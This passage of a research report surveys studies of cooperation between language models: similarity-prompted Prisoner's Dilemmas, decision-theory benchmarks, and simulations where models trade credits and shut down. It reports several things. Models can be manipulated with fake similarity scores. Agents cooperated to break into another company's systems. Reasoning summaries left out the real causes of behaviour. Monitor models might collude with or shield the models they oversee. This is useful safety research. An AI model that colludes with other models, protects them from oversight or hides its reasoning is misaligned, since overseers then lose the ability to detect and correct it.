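| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who reciprocates cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
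| Intelligence | Anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 40.43 |

Mirror came first, but a single different judgment could have put the coalition ahead. Mirror shared with eight of the nine strategies, and the same eight shared with it. The coalition shared with only three, while seven shared with it. The coalition lost its lead because Chivalry punished it for taking from Generous.

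Mirror's rule is almost the same as FairBot's and has the same circularity, since two Mirrors could consistently both share or both take. The language model acting as judge decided that they would both share, without a theorem or coin toss to settle it. He calls this "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A more suspicious judge could have decided otherwise without misreading either strategy.

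A language model reading a strategy thus relies on judgment instead of proof. Unlike a matching program, a competent reader should treat a reworded strategy just like the original, and it can also make sense of a strategy too vague for any proof. But it can make mistakes, and a strategy that others misread as selfish loses about five times as much as it saves by not sharing.

Glass had two other models decide all 81 cases again to see how much the decisions depended on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, though another Claude model replaced Fable in eight cases that a safety filter had blocked. The disagreements were mostly about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was generous enough to deserve the coalition's punishment. Agreement was high, but the strategies were short, nobody was trying to fool the judges, and the rules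 banned secret handshakes, in which strategies cooperate after recognising an agreed phrase.

Nor could a player publish one strategy and follow another, because the judge took each decision from the published text.

Glass also simulated how populations of these strategies would evolve. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator in equal shares, and Generous nearly extinct. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected Generous, and the coalition nearly disappeared. The strategies in each final population cooperate with one another, so there is again more than one cooperative outcome when agents read each other's strategies.

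He concludes that such games reward FDT over CDT, because Mirror shares when taking would earn the dictator more. But as in other program games, a designer who follows CDT could also submit Mirror.

### Telling models how similar they are

When models can't read anything about each other, they rarely cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. All six consistently defected when they played a game once with no further arrangement.

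The researchers then added four arrangements that can make cooperation an equilibrium: repeating the game, showing players their partners' past behaviour, letting players delegate their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts for payments that depend on their actions. Contracts and mediation worked best. Mediation resembles a program game because the mediator publishes in advance what it will do depending on who delegates to it. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. The arrangements increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful models spread, so they did not depend on models being naive.

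In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead told each model how similar it was to the other player. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Nine models each made ten decisions at every level of similarity from 0% to 100%.

Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The others did not follow this pattern:

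- GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over a separate player.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Many models read the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice as they did. They then had to guess what the other player would do if it didn't match their choice. If it would defect, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50%. If it would do the opposite of whatever they did, defecting is worth *b* + 3(1 − *b*), and cooperation is better only above 75%. Most models assumed it would defect. Calculating expected payoffs in this way is EDT reasoning, and in their written explanations the models mostly presented it as the way to maximise their own payoff, seldom as concern for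 the other player.

The source of the score had little effect on how the models behaved. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score measured agreement on moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions or, as a control, random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to real ones.

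A defector can also receive a high random score, so models that cooperate because of high scores are exploitable. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

They also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers and had the models play each other. With scores based on moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, close to three-quarters of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With scores based on the exam questions, where the models' answers differed a lot, it was 1.02. When models instead rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, the ratings were much higher and the payoff rose to 1.62. The ratings were higher because the explanations looked familiar, although the models were no more alike than before.

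### What models think about Newcomb-like problems

A model's decision theory may affect whether it cooperates with a copy of itself. DTBench, by Oesterheld and colleagues, is a set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent faces a copy of itself or an accurate predictor. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions, such as what evidential decision theory (EDT) would recommend in a given case, have correct answers. Another 130 are about what the model itself would do.

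Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on the first group, where guessing would score 40%. The best models therefore understand the theories well enough to apply any of them.

The questions about attitudes have no agreed answers, but in 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which also found a link between capability and favouring EDT. However, most of the questions do not separate EDT from FDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, which tested models from early 2026, found that they take one box but smoke, which fits FDT but not the standard form of EDT. When asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out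 of 100 trials.

Nobody has established that better reasoning leads models to one-box. Their training data could also explain it, since models learn from text that includes many online arguments for FDT, and companies may train one model on another's answers. Models' views can change with training. After reinforcement learning in a set of experimental environments, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory.

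### Why a model cooperates

A model's stated theory may not explain its behaviour. Suppose a model gives up a few credits so that another model can earn many more. It may care about the other model, expect something in return, expect the other to spend the credits on goals they share, or reason that a copy will make the same choice. These explanations all predict the same generous act but different behaviour in other situations. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that a model that cares about its copy should still help when their rewards conflict, whereas one that helps because of shared goals should stop.

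They try to separate these motives for cooperating by changing one at a time. In their simulated world, each model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model under test chooses between packages of work for itself and another model. For example, one package might pay 1 credit to the tested model alone, and the other might pay 100 credits to the other model alone.

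In the basic version, the other model never learns of the choice, which removes one reason to expect a favour in return. A second version shows the choices to future partners. If a model is more generous in this version, reputation is probably the reason, since nothing about the other model has changed.

In another comparison, the prompt describes the other model as a copy with the same memory and changes only one word, calling it either the model's "continuation" or its "fork". Either copy would be equally useful as a partner, so Perrault and Wilder take any difference in treatment as a sign of concern that depends on how close the other model seems. They also offer rewards in the form of tasks that a model prefers, which another model can't save up and spend on shared goals as it could with credits.

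GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself. It was usually willing to shut down to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never to give them to a fork. With other models, it was more generous when its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it acts out of concern for instances it regards as close to itself, and mostly out of self-interest with the rest. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly and showed some concern for every kind of partner.

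Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone and would shut down to keep another model running. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Fable was generous whether or not its choices were public, so its cooperation seems to depend little on reputation.

The word "concern" may be misleading for a continuation, because a model that regards its continuation as itself isn't sacrificing anything for another when it shuts down. The experiment shows that the description matters, but it can't establish whether the model cares about someone else or has a wider idea of who it is.

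In a third version, which comes closest to the argument for cooperating with copies, the model is told that the evaluation will run many times and that success means a high average score across all its runs. A model can then raise its average by giving to its copies whenever they gain more than it loses. Only Fable moved in this direction, by valuing credits for its copies above credits for others. GPT-5.6 Sol became more selfish, even though it names FDT as the correct theory when asked, so knowing and even endorsing the argument for cooperating with a copy evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

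Perrault and Wilder prefer to infer motives from choices because written reasoning can be incomplete. In several cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour changed while the published summaries of its reasoning hardly mentioned the cause. Such omissions also weaken the evidence from the explanations that Kundu and colleagues analysed. But choices in a simulation are imperfect evidence too. GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19% of basic trials that the situation might be a test or artificial, and Perrault and Wilder stress that changes in framing can alter the models' behaviour dramatically. They present the results mainly to demonstrate a method for future models with more stable dispositions.

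### When cooperation is collusion

So far in this report, cooperation has meant a better outcome for the players, but people outside the game may want the players to fail to cooperate. Two companies' pricing agents could cooperate to overcharge customers, and an AI system assigned to monitor another could keep quiet about what it sees. In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to break into another company's systems during a security evaluation, and it remains unclear why they helped each other.

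Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied one possible motive, consideration for another model's welfare, by placing five models in seven work settings. In one, a model held every place in a shared computing queue when another agent arrived that could make no progress unless the model gave up some of its places. In another, a model managed an agent that received hostile comments on its work, and the model could comfort the agent or report the reviewer.

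Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall and GPT-5.5 the least, but the ranking varied a lot between settings. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged over the settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues note that a model that regards monitoring or shutdown as harmful might protect other models from them, but nobody has yet shown that considerate models collude more.

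How to prevent such cooperation depends on its motive. If two models cooperate only because their goals agree, a designer can reward the monitor for catching the other model's mistakes, but this may not be enough if the monitor cares about the other model for its own sake. In tests by Kundu and colleagues, models from different companies readily judged themselves similar and cooperated on that basis, so a monitor from a different family may not be safer.

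The theory of partial transparency suggests preventing collusion by limiting what models can learn about each other, but this might not work either. The theory assumes that players choose their programs rationally, but some language models cooperated when their only information was a random number labelled as similarity.
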